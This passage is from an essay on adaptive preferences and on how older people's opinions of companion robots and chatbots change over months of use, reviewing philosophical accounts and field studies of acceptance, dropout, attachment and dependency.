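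The philosopher Serene Khader offers a narrower account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we would expect the person to change under better conditions. Outsiders then have grounds to discuss the preference with the person and to improve the person's conditions, though they may find in the process that they misjudged it. Khader does not conclude that people with such preferences are incapable of running their own lives.

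That last possibility matters because people with few options often make shrewd bargains. The resident's wish to keep the robot is consistent with basic flourishing, so Khader's account gives no reason to question it. A wish to have the robot and no visitors at all might be inconsistent with flourishing if it left her isolated. Before drawing that conclusion, staff should ask what she gets out of refusing visits. She may have found that turning down evening visits persuades the staff to spend longer with her in the morning, in which case she still values human company and is managing a shortage of it well.

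### The case for wanting what one can have

Defenders of adaptation think its critics overlook how sensible it can be. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that it is unwise to keep desires one cannot satisfy. Such desires lead to disappointment, make people anxious about things beyond their control, can be unpleasant simply to have, and compete with desires that could be satisfied. Giving them up can also be a form of independence, because anyone who can grant or refuse what a person badly wants has power over that person. For example, if a resident longs for a visit every evening, her happiness depends on the staff rota.

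Breakey argues that critics lump this reasonable process together with several worse ones. The table applies the five processes Breakey distinguishes to a resident who has stopped asking for visits.

| Process | What the resident might think | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | "I'd like a visit, but it's selfish to ask when others are worse off." | She still wants visits but thinks it wrong to act on the wish |
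| Resignation | "It makes no difference what I want." | She still wants visits but thinks her wishes count for nothing |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Waiting for them made me miserable, so I've let it go." | She no longer wants visits |
| Sour grapes | "Those visits were no use to anybody." | She holds a belief about visits that she has no evidence for |
| Negative habituation | "All they ever did was look at their watches." | She still wants visits but dwells on their faults |

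In three of the five cases she still wants the visits. Breakey makes a similar point about Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. She had not come to prefer it, so Breakey considers her resigned and thinks her case tells us little about what is wrong with changed preferences. Similarly, a care home resident who has stopped asking for visits may still want them, and staff can often find out by asking what she would like if it were no trouble to anyone.

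If the resident really has let the wish go, Breakey would respect the resulting preference, provided the resident was right about her situation. Breakey accepts that people can adapt by mistake when they do not know what else is open to them. If the manager plans to hire evening staff in September and has not told anyone, the resident has given up on something she could soon have. Even a deliberate adaptation based on accurate beliefs may be troubling. Colburn notes the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that Elster's account gives no way to distinguish healthy character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with drastically reduced options sets out to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy.

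As Breakey reports it, Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. The preference can have any origin, as long as the person could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, so forbidding her to play would do her real harm, and her parents' coercion is no reason to do it.

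To apply Bruckner's test, somebody could tell the resident that her liking for the robot grew as the visits fell, and ask whether she still wants to keep it. If she thinks it over and says yes, her preference counts, and it should count even if she would never have developed it in a better-staffed home. But her wanting to keep the robot doesn't mean she endorses losing the visits.

The test can fail because circumstances can shape both people's preferences and the standards they use to judge them. Colburn discusses an example from Marilyn Friedman in which a woman has learned to want to be obedient to her husband. She dislikes washing the dishes and, on reflection, disapproves of that dislike, but her reflection is less trustworthy than the dislike itself. Many older people have likewise learned that they should not be a burden, and a resident who judges her own wishes by that rule will sincerely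 endorse having no visitors. It is also hard to say how much reflection the test should require. Almost any preference would pass if a moment's thought were enough, but almost none would if people needed full knowledge of every alternative.

Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that even if some of these preferences are a problem, their being adaptive cannot be the reason. Two residents might both prefer to spend the evening with a robot rather than a carer, one because she has disliked small talk all her life, and the other because she came to prefer the robot after people stopped visiting. Spending evenings without people is presumably bad for both of them or for neither, and if it harms neither, it is not obvious why the second woman's preference should count for less.

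*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences do contain a fault of their own. It argues that people sometimes make an error in reasoning by changing the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. The resident might have valued visits in January because they were "good company", meaning that somebody knew her and cared how she was. If in July she prefers the robot because it is "good company", but now means that it answers when she speaks, she appears to be applying the same standard but has lowered it. This would be a mistake whether or not the robot was good for her. It would not be a mistake to say openly that she used to want one thing from her evenings and now wants another.

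Dorsey's argument still allows a preference's history to count as evidence. When a preference rises and falls with the supply of visits, it is weak evidence of whether visits or robots are better for the person. This is Elster's point about the labourer, and one can accept it without thinking anything is wrong with the preference itself. A preference may also be worth satisfying now even though it would have been better never to acquire it. By July the resident may be better off with the robot than without it, although in January she would have done better to keep her five visits.

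### Taking people's word for it

Disabled people have long had reason to distrust talk of adaptive preferences. Many say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be without their disability, and other people often reply that they have merely adjusted to a misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, most fully in *The Minority Body* (2016), that this reply is too simple. She holds that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off, though the way society treats them may well do so.

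Barnes accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but argues that observers usually have no separate evidence that a particular person's preferences are adaptive. They suspect adaptation because they already believe that disability is bad, then use that suspicion to dismiss disabled people who say otherwise. Nothing a disabled person said could count against such a belief. The same reasoning would once have allowed people to dismiss gay men and women who said they were happy as they were.

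Critics doubt that testimony is such strong evidence. The medical ethicists Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if disability were a mere difference, it would be hard to explain why causing one is seriously wrong. Barnes answers that it can be wrong to impose a drastic change on someone without their consent, even if their new life is no worse than the old one. The critics do not think this explains enough. But Barnes's answer shows that a person can truthfully say their life is good and still have a complaint about how they came to lead it, which people arguing about robots tend to miss.

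Older people face the same kind of dismissal. A visitor who would hate to spend an evening talking to a machine may assume that anyone who enjoys it has given up, and will take any cheerful remark as further proof. This is especially likely if the visitor is young and healthy and has never been grateful to have something repeated patiently. Elster's own principle gives more weight to the resident's view, because she has spent evenings with both staff and the robot, while most people who pity her have done neither.

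The comparison with disability has limits. The resident's age and frailty are facts about her, but the home decides how many evening visits she gets and could reverse that decision without doubting her word. Her opinion also changed over the same months in which her visits fell, which suggests that she may have adapted. That is a reason to ask her more questions. It would justify discounting her answer only if further questioning also pointed to adaptation, for instance if she could not say what she liked about the robot or changed her mind as soon as a visitor appeared.

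### How to judge the resident's preference

The accounts divide over three questions, and each calls for different evidence. Elster and Colburn ask how the preference arose. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", because two people can say the same thing for very different reasons. For the resident, the useful history is when each visit stopped, what the staff told her about it, and when she began to enjoy the robot. If she was already using it happily in February and the visits were not cut until April, the cut cannot explain her change of mind.

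Bruckner asks whether the resident would keep her preference on reflection, and on Colburn's account it is important that she know how it arose. Someone has to tell her, and it should not be the manager who decided on the cut. She must also be able to follow the explanation, which some residents with dementia cannot. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader ask mainly whether the preference serves her good, or at least leaves her able to pursue it. The evidence for that includes her own account, how she sleeps, whether her mood has changed and how many people she talks to in a week.

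The answers may conflict. The resident might have warmed to the robot only because the visits stopped, still want to keep it after hearing this, and be lonelier than she was in January. Breakey suggests that an adapted preference is a good reason for a person to consent to or refuse something done to her, but a poor reason for allocating resources or opportunities to others. The home should therefore let her keep the robot if she wants it. Her wish would not justify giving the next resident two visits a week instead of five, because that person has not adapted to anything yet.

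## How opinions change over months of living with a robot

Researchers can't tell much from the resident's remark in July about how she came to like the robot. They can learn more by leaving a robot in people's homes and asking about it every few weeks. When a Dutch team did this for up to six months, ratings of the robot fell and then rose. Some of the rise may have come from unhappy users leaving the study. Other users probably did change their minds, as the resident did, though not always because they had found out anything good about the robot.

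### The Karotz study

For *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 Karotz robots in homes and collected users' opinions at six points through questionnaires and interviews. Karotz is a rabbit-shaped robot, 30 centimetres tall, that reads out news and weather, plays the radio and gives reminders. It also says random phrases, which the researchers included to make it seem more alive. Users' evaluations dropped at first and rose after longer use. The researchers consider this consistent with the mere-exposure effect, in which people like a thing more as it becomes familiar.

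Twenty-one of the users also agreed to a series of interviews, which *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) describes in detail. The interviewees included students in shared houses, parents of young children, couples and people living alone. The researchers wanted a mix of households and did not look for people who needed care. The robot spoke no Dutch, so everyone had to use English or German. The study is therefore a better guide to how opinions of a household robot develop in general than to how an 82-year-old in a care home would feel about one.

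De Graaf and colleagues divide acceptance into six phases. In the expectation phase, people learn about a machine and imagine living with it. They first meet it in the encounter phase, and in the adoption phase they try it at home and decide whether to use it. During adaptation, they explore it further and adjust it to their needs. By the integration phase, it is part of their routine and they no longer pay it much attention. In the identification phase, they become attached to it and treat it as a personal possession that expresses something about them.

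The researchers held a round of interviews at the expected start of each phase and coded 1,663 experiences from what people said. The percentages in the table are shares of the experiences coded in each round.

| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | Most frequent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Two weeks before the robot arrived | 21 | Imagining life with it (36%) |
| Encounter | The day it arrived | 21 | Its possible benefits (19%) |
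| Adoption | Two weeks after | 18 | Exploring what it could do (21%) |
| Adaptation | One month after | 17 | Exploring what it could do (15%) |
| Integration | Two months after | 13 | Having become familiar with it (21%) |
| Identification | Six months after | 7 | Having become familiar with it (22%) |

After a month, a 57-year-old woman said her early astonishment was wearing off and called this "just a habituation process". By two months the novelty had gone completely, and users had settled on a few favourite functions. Some now listened to the radio through the robot instead of on their old equipment. At six months, one student found the robot boring and compared it to a toy, while others said they would miss it. Most of the remaining participants valued its sociability more than its usefulness.

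The interviews matched the phases fairly well, but the method made a good match likely. Some questions depended on the phase people were supposed to have reached, and people asked about their routines will talk about them. The researchers also warn that phases can overlap or repeat and that the timing will differ between technologies. Even at six months, users talked more about fitting the robot into their lives than about being attached to it.

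The framework treats acceptance as a process that ideally ends with a person embracing the technology. Somebody who tries the rabbit for a month, decides that a phone is quicker and puts the rabbit in a cupboard has dropped out of that process, but has also made an informed choice between real alternatives. Their verdict on whether the robot is worth having deserves as much weight as that of someone who kept it.

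### Who was left after six months

Of the 21 people, 13 remained at two months and only seven were still giving interviews at six months. De Graaf and colleagues noted that the participants at two months were already more positive about the robot's benefits, now that those who rejected it had left.

When participants drop out of a study, the average rating can rise even if nobody comes to like the robot more. Suppose 21 people rate a robot out of ten. Seven give it a 7 and 14 give it a 4, so the average is 5. If the 14 drop out and the others keep their ratings, the average rises to 7. Even if the remaining seven lowered their ratings to 6, the average would still rise from 5 to 6.

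The early fall in the Dutch average suggests that people really were disappointed. If opinions had stayed fixed and the least satisfied users had left first, the average would have risen from the start. Dropout may explain the later rise, though, because ten of the 14 people who left the interviews did so after the first month.

It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to dropout. The interview group was less than a third of the 70 households, and the others may have been more or less likely to leave. Some people also leave studies because they move house or get tired of answering questions. Plotting the ratings of only those people who answered every questionnaire would be one check. If their scores also fell and then rose, some users' opinions did recover. But this would not show that the opinions of those who left would have recovered too if they had kept the robot longer.

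The reward for taking part may have made dropout worse. Participants who completed both the questionnaires and the interviews could keep their robot, which gave people a reason to stay only if they wanted to keep it.

In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning the robot in the same project. They conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and has to do something relevant to keep them. In the interview paper, they attribute dropout to a gap between what people expected and what the robot could do. The people who left had therefore learned something about the robot that an average taken at six months leaves out.

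In a care home, dropout is harder to spot because nobody formally leaves a study. A resident who dislikes a companion robot may ask staff to take it away, or avoid the lounge where it stands. If the home surveys only the robot's current users, it will miss these residents. Approval will seem to grow if unhappy users stop using the robot sooner than happy ones.

### What changes a user's mind

The clearest reason to change an opinion is finding out that it was mistaken. For *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Askari and colleagues (2025) questioned 90 people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. About a third were older people receiving care, and the rest were their relatives and professional carers. Most of the older people had a small tabletop robot at home for two weeks, or for six weeks in Italy. It spoke reminders and suggestions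 that their carers had entered. The researchers interviewed participants at the beginning, middle and end of each trial.

Many of the older people expected to talk to the robot as they would to Siri. It couldn't respond to speech, and some were disappointed within days. Yet after using it for a while, most participants considered it useful, especially for medication reminders. They had replaced a false idea of the robot with a more accurate one, and both their disappointment and their later approval were reasonable responses to what they had learned about it.

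Experience can just as reasonably lower an opinion. In *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017), seven Swedish women aged 76 to 90 lived with a larger robot called Hobbit for three weeks. It patrolled their homes, gave reminders and was supposed to pick things up from the floor. The women's first impressions either lasted or became more negative. One woman put her glasses case on the floor and pointed at it. The robot announced that it had found the case, moved closer and then could not detect it. She sent the robot back to its charger and picked up the case with her own gripper.

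Learning to operate a machine also gives people a reason to think better of it, because it can then do more for them. When Karotz arrived, a 55-year-old woman could not get it to tell her the weather. A man whose robot made noise at night learned how to silence it. Lack of skill can make a robot seem worse than it is. Most of the women with Hobbit said that its patrols and reminders worked only occasionally. The robot's logs showed that they had often sent it to its charger with the "rest" function, which was meant for when they were asleep or out.

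People can look skilled with a robot partly because they accommodate it. The women tried different voices, dialects and wordings, hoping Hobbit would understand them. Someone who succeeds gets more out of the robot but has to speak unnaturally. If they stop noticing the effort, they may rate the robot more highly even though the effort remains.

People's opinions of a robot become more reliable as its novelty fades, even if they learn nothing new about it, because excitement can inflate an early rating and the strangeness of a machine can depress it. Novelty lasted about two months with Karotz and four weeks in a smartphone study mentioned by de Graaf and colleagues. Frennert and colleagues recommend trials of at least two months to understand long-term experience, but their own lasted three weeks.

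People may also rate a robot well early in a trial partly because they enjoy the visitors it brings. The Swedish women used Hobbit more when they had visitors, and one found it easier to invite friends because the robot became the centre of attention. The researchers visited often too. This company is a real benefit to someone who lives alone, but much of it would end when the robot became ordinary and the researchers stopped coming.

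Once the novelty has gone, habit may keep people using a machine. De Graaf and colleagues cite research by Lally and colleagues in which people took an average of 66 days to form a habit, ranging from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 days for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. Somebody who asks the robot rabbit for the weather every morning may keep doing so without ever considering whether the phone would be better. Their continued use shows that the robot is tolerable and convenient, but is weak evidence that they prefer it.

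The mere-exposure effect can make people like a robot more even if they learn nothing new about it. Somebody might grow fond of a robot rabbit on the sideboard without ever switching it on. This could explain the later rise in the Karotz ratings, but so could learning or participants dropping out, and mere exposure alone would not predict the initial fall. In *Long-term acceptance of social robots in domestic environments*, the same researchers, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), write that the growing presence of robots "does not automatically result in gradual acceptance".

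An earlier study of older people leaves the same doubt. For *Sharing a life with Harvey*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Klamer (2015) installed Harvey, a social robot for promoting health, in older people's homes for three ten-day visits. As people became familiar with it, they judged it more useful, intelligent and sociable. Higher ratings for usefulness suggest learning, because people can find out by trying whether a robot helps them. But thirty days is also long enough to grow fond of a robot, and people who are fond of something may judge its merits more generously.

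If a person has become fond of a robot through being around it, that is still a reason to let them keep it, but they might have become equally fond of someone who visited regularly.

People may also talk themselves into liking a machine. The psychologist Leon Festinger used the term dissonance for the discomfort people feel when they act against their own attitudes. Somebody who uses a robot every day but thinks it is a waste of time can relieve this discomfort by giving up the robot or by deciding that it is not so bad. De Graaf and colleagues expect users who hear bad things about a technology to respond in one of these ways. They cite earlier findings that people become more willing to ignore a technology's shortcomings as they grow familiar with it. A user who plays down the faults to justify keeping the robot has no new evidence in its favour, so the higher rating should not count for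 more than the earlier one.

The Karotz interviews provide almost no direct evidence of dissonance. The researchers had a code for users seeking confirmation, but its share of experiences rounded to zero percent in every set of interviews. That does not rule out dissonance, because people seldom notice that they are justifying themselves. These users also had little to justify, since they had volunteered and paid nothing. A family that has paid for a Paro has a stronger motive to find it worthwhile.

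Some answers in the study by Hofstede and colleagues could reflect dissonance, politeness or an honest mixed opinion. Older people said they always followed the robot's reminders but tended to disagree that it influenced them, with average scores ranging from 1.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, depending on the country and the robot. One Dutch participant "did not really need the reminders" but still called them useful.

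People can also rate a robot as useful without wanting it for themselves. Most of the older people in that study thought the system would be especially helpful for people frailer than themselves. All seven Swedish women saw themselves as representing older and frailer people who might need robots. They thought the trial was interesting to take part in, but had never decided that they needed a robot. Researchers who want to know whether people endorse having a robot in their own home have to ask them about their own home.

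### Before and after a single meeting

The two studies with the most care residents and patients gave each person much less time with a robot. In *The Impact of Real-World Interaction* (2025), 100 residents of six long-term care homes in Poland first rated a humanoid robot called TIAGo from a photograph. They then spent 90 to 150 minutes with it, trying functions such as reminders, exercises, games and video calls, and rated it again. The average rating of its likeability rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5, and of its intelligence from 4.2 to 4.4. The change in its safety rating, from 3.7 to 3.9, was not statistically significant.

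Residents clearly learned something from the meeting. One of the largest gains was in their rating of how TIAGo moves, which a photograph cannot show. On a scale from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly", the average rose from 3.4 to 4.0. They also found TIAGo friendlier and kinder than they had expected. Their average rating from dislike to like rose from 3.9 to 4.2, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

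The study had no comparison group of residents who rated the photograph twice without meeting the robot, so part of the improvement may have had other causes. Some people may have given kinder answers because the researchers had just spent a couple of hours with them. The study also lists novelty as a possible influence on a first meeting. Loneliness seems to have mattered too, since residents who reported high levels of it had about three times the odds of rating the robot as more humanlike after meeting it. The robot's abilities were the same for everyone, so they alone cannot explain this difference.

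Ratings of a hospital robot in Paris rose over about a year, but not because patients changed their minds about it. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, 2025) describes trials of ARI, a humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall, at a day hospital for older patients. Between May 2023 and July 2024, 65 patients and 32 relatives or friends talked to ARI and rated it. The acceptability scale ran from 6 to 30, and the usability scale, which measured how well people could operate the robot, ran up to 100.

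| Wave | People | Acceptability | Usability | Changes to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | 14 | 15.4 | 47.9 | First version |
| September to December 2023 | 43 | 20.9 | 57.4 | New dialogue system using a large language model |
| March to May 2024 | 40 | 22.5 | 69.3 | Better speech recognition and tracking, refined dialogue |

Each wave had different participants, who met the robot only once, in a session of about 45 minutes. The robot also kept improving. A patient in the first wave complained that it often suggested going to lunch. Engineers then gave it a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and by the third wave some people preferred its answers to the reception staff's. The later groups were probably more favourable because they met a better machine.

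The upgrades may not explain the whole rise, because the groups could have differed in other ways and the first group was very small. But acceptability rose most when the new dialogue system arrived, and people's ratings of the robot's response time improved sharply between the same two waves. The average acceptability score in the third wave was still below 25.81, the threshold for a marketable product.

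Dropout was less of a problem in Paris than in the Dutch study. Thirteen of the 110 people who agreed to take part did not finish, because staff called patients away to medical appointments. These interruptions probably had nothing to do with whether people liked ARI, so they should not have made the remaining group more favourable to it.

If a company regularly updates a talking companion, the companion's ratings could rise for three reasons at once: the product has improved, users have got used to it, and unhappy users have left. To begin separating these effects, the company would have to record which software version each person rated and how long they had used the companion.

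### How to tell the explanations apart

To measure the effect of dropout, researchers can keep questioning people after they give up the robot. If the 14 dissatisfied people in the earlier example answered the phone at six months and still rated the robot 4, the original group's average would be 5.0 instead of 7.0. Researchers could also ask these people what they now use instead. Such interviews are practical, since Frennert and colleagues returned to the Swedish women about a week after each trial ended, when the robot was no longer in the home.

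Researchers also need a randomly chosen comparison group without robots, because news stories, the time of year or answering the same questions repeatedly might also change opinions. Such trials are possible with older people. Hofstede and colleagues describe an eight-week study by Tanaka and colleagues that compared a control group with older women who had used a communication robot. The study measured the women's sleep and cognitive function, but not their opinion of the robot.

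Researchers could separate mere exposure from learning by adding a third group that lives with a robot that stays switched off. Suppose liking rises by 1.5 points in homes with a working robot, by 0.5 points in homes with an inactive one and not at all in homes without one. About one point of the rise would then come from what the robot does, and half a point from its presence. The one point could still partly reflect dissonance and habit as well as learning.

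Even a trial like this would not show whether the 82-year-old resident adapted to losing her visits. To find out, the home would need to compare residents who have a robot and still get five visits a week with residents who have a robot and get only two. If both groups come to like the robot equally, her change of mind probably had another cause. If only the residents who lost visits come to like it, adaptation becomes more likely. But those residents also have more empty evenings to use the robot and learn what it can do, so the researchers would have to account for how much each person used it.

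Users' own reasons can help to fill this gap, because people may give a robot the same rating months apart for different reasons. De Graaf found in *Living with robots* that as people gain experience with a robot, their acceptance depends less on beliefs about control, such as whether they have the skills to use it, and more on their attitude to the robot itself. Somebody who has learned what a robot is good for should be able to name something it does well. A user who can say only that they have got used to it may be describing habituation or mere exposure.

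Researchers should check these reasons against what people do. The Swedish women said they liked having the internet, games, television, radio and audiobooks together in one robot, but the researchers saw that they mostly kept using their ordinary televisions and computers. The women were probably sincere, but they were not getting the benefit they described.

Asking again about earlier complaints also helps. If the resident said in February that the robot talked too loudly and does not mention it in July, she may have learned to turn down the volume, stopped noticing the noise or decided that complaining was pointless. The home can find out by asking her whether the robot is still too loud.

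## Attachment, dependence and the loss of a robot

The resident's remark in July that she would miss the robot also needs a follow-up question. She could mean that the robot does her good, that she has come to need it, or that it has taken the place of the visits she lost. Researchers have taken robots away from a few older people to see how they got on. Most of them missed the machine, but that alone doesn't show why.

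### Three reasons to miss a robot

Suppose the resident rates her loneliness from 1 (least lonely) to 5 (most lonely) before the robot comes, while she has it, and after the home removes it.

| Why she misses it | Before the robot | With the robot | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did her good | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| She had come to need it | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It had replaced visits | 1 (five visits a week) | 2 (two visits) | 3 (two visits) |

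Her loneliness rises from 2 to 3 in every case when the robot is removed, so only her score from before it arrived can distinguish the cases. If the robot helped her, removing it returns her loneliness to its original level of 3. If she came to depend on it, she was no less lonely with it than before it arrived, but losing it leaves her lonelier than she was originally. If it replaced staff visits, it made evenings without staff more bearable, but she had been less lonely when staff visited.

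The home should respond differently in each case. If the robot does her good, it is worth returning to her. If she has come to need a robot that does her no good, staff might help her to use it less and be more cautious about offering one to the next resident. If the robot has replaced visits, she has lost the visits, and returning the robot is only a partial remedy.

### Thirteen people who lost a robot

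Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues placed RoBoHoN, a talking humanoid robot about 20 centimetres tall, with older people near Osaka (*Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, 2023). They report results for 13 people, whose average age was 83. Twelve lived alone at home and one had a private room in a nursing home. Most saw relatives about once a month. The robot chatted about news and weather, sang, danced, and wished them good morning and good night.

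After one to four months, the researchers took the robot away. They gave participants a questionnaire then and again two months later, when they also interviewed them and a relative or carer. Between the two questionnaires, average agreement with "I feel lonely" rose from 1.77 to 2.77 on a five-point scale, while scores for closeness to the robot barely changed, from 4.69 to 4.62. Nine participants said they had felt lonely for a week or less after losing the robot, three for a month or more, and one not at all, but nobody regretted having had it.

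A one-point rise in loneliness is consistent with every row of the table above. Yamazaki and colleagues could not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived, so the participants may have ended up lonelier than they began or merely returned to where they were. The study also had no comparison group, so something other than the robot's removal, such as illness, may have made people lonelier. The interviews give some reason to suspect this, because most participants said they had adjusted within a week, yet as a group they were lonelier two months later. Relatives and carers saw a much smaller rise, from 2.53 to 2.80, which could easily be due to chance.

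The results also omit the people who may have valued the robot most. Three other participants bought a RoBoHoN when the researchers came to collect theirs, and two withdrew, so Yamazaki and colleagues had no data on how these five coped without one. Buying a replacement is stronger evidence of wanting a robot than a questionnaire answer, but people might buy one for any of the three reasons.

Individual cases reveal more than the averages. An 84-year-old woman said that talking to the robot had made her less shy with people, and that this lasted after it left. If she was right, the benefit didn't depend on keeping the robot. An 86-year-old still thought of her robot about seven times a day and hoped it would come back. Another woman's daughter suspected that her mother was relieved that it was gone, because the mother had accidentally set a morning alarm on the robot and worried about when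 it would speak.

The woman in the nursing home had screamed and yelled daily before she got the robot. Her carer reported that she did so more and more often after the robot was gone, especially at night. Only then did the carer realise that talking to it had kept the woman quiet. The carer still opposed bringing it back, for fear that this might make matters worse. The woman may have lost something that helped her, or she may have become dependent on it. A record of how often she had screamed before the robot came would have helped to show which.

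How much people miss a robot also depends on what else they have. Those who recovered quickly mentioned housework, day care, visitors and, in one case, an eye problem that needed attention. *Living with a robot at home* describes care residents in Canada who used a robot for video visits. After it was taken away, one said, "I have a friend and he left." Another had enjoyed seeing his family through the robot but expected to manage without it, because he could ring them from the telephone beside his bed. He may have valued the robot as much as the first resident did, but missed it less because he had another way to talk to his family.

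### What counts as attachment

People can say they would miss a robot without being very attached to it. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages. Pepper, a humanoid robot, gave each person eight short lessons about the Seven Wonders of the World. For ten of them, Pepper expressed emotion through its voice, head and arms in four lessons and behaved neutrally in the other four. The remaining four people saw only the neutral behaviour.

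Attachment to the robot was mostly low to medium and did not change significantly over the four weeks, and the robot's emotive behaviour made no significant difference to it overall. The researchers had expected attachment to start low, grow, and be stronger when the robot seemed to have feelings. Two people scored high the first time they answered the attachment questionnaire and stayed high.

When the researchers asked at the end, "Will you miss Pepper?", four people said yes, but two of them had low attachment scores. Those two may have been polite, or may have meant that they would miss the sessions. Each lesson lasted only five to eight minutes, so nobody spent much more than an hour with Pepper, and we can infer little from the results about a robot that shares someone's home for months. With only 14 people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect of the emotive behaviour.

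Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, argue that robot researchers use the word "attachment" too freely. On their account, a person has some kind of tie to a robot if the relationship outlasts the novelty, matters to the person, leads them to seek contact, and makes actual separation distressing. Attachment in the developmental psychologist's sense also requires that the person prefer this particular robot to a matched alternative, turn to it for comfort when frightened or unwell, and feel secure enough in its presence to explore.

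By this standard, the resident's July remark is weak evidence even of a tie, because she was only imagining the robot's absence. So were the Karotz users who said they would miss their robot. The people who lost a RoBoHoN come closer to meeting the standard, since they went through a real separation, but nobody offered them a matched alternative. The 86-year-old did meet a robot dog at her day centre and preferred RoBoHoN because it could speak. Her preference was for an ability that any other RoBoHoN would also have.

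The home could test whether a resident is attached to one particular robot by offering her an identical machine that has no history with her. If she is just as happy with it, she values what this type of robot does, and the home can replace hers when it breaks. If she wants her own back, a company that wipes her robot's memory during a repair would take something from her that a new machine can't restore.

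Khan and Blagrove also warn that a robot that stops responding is a broken machine as well as an absent companion, so its silence may upset someone the way a dead television would. Researchers could partly allow for this by also withdrawing a device that is useful but not sociable, and comparing the reactions. They should then give the robot back, because if something such as sleep or calm recovers, the robot was probably supporting it.

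### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but not always. Somebody may reach for their phone more and more often while enjoying it less. Hours of use reflect how often a person turns to a machine, so they measure wanting better than liking. The same is true of how much the person expects to miss it.

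People can also want something and wish they didn't. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A resident who keeps using a robot and wishes she used it less accepts it by most measures, but she does not endorse how much she uses it.

The best evidence that how much people want artificial company can differ from how much they like it comes from research on chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers altered a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and showed an interest in building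 a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions. People's sadness about conversations ending rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. At the end, 44 percent of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

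Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how each person's liking and wanting had changed, measuring wanting by sadness about conversations ending.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less show what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. This pattern was about four percentage points more common with a warm version of the chatbot than with a cold one, or one extra person in every 23, so most of the group would probably have shown it with a cold version too. The effect was stronger for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, at one extra person in 11.

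Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something because it was good. Kirk and colleagues recognise that excitement also fades while attachment deepens in healthy human relationships, but say that those relationships bring understanding and other benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Using a warm version for a month made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics.

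These numbers should not be applied directly to frail older people. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, and many were probably not lonely, so a companion could do little to improve their lives. They talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day because a study asked them to. A resident with two visits a week has more empty hours to fill, so she could gain more from a companion and also come to depend on it more. A robot on her table that reminds her to take her pills may also affect her differently from a chatbot. But her enjoyment of the robot and her reluctance to lose it could still move in opposite directions, as they have with other technologies.

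One small study suggests that the loneliest older people won't necessarily cling to a robot. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling gave a robot dinosaur to 29 people living in their own homes or in nursing homes. Most used it slightly less as time went on, and changes in use were unrelated to loneliness. Some aspects of acceptance fell, particularly among people with less social support. Baisch and Kolling suggest that an artificial companion may remind people that they are lonely. The study lasted only two weeks, though, so acceptance may have fallen simply because the novelty wore off.

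A care home can ask residents about liking and wanting separately. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes statements about turning to an AI companion for comfort, spending more time with it than intended, and becoming restless if not allowed to use it. A resident who agrees only with the statement about comfort is in a different position from one who agrees only with the other two, although both might say they would miss the robot.

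### Artificial company as a remedy for loneliness

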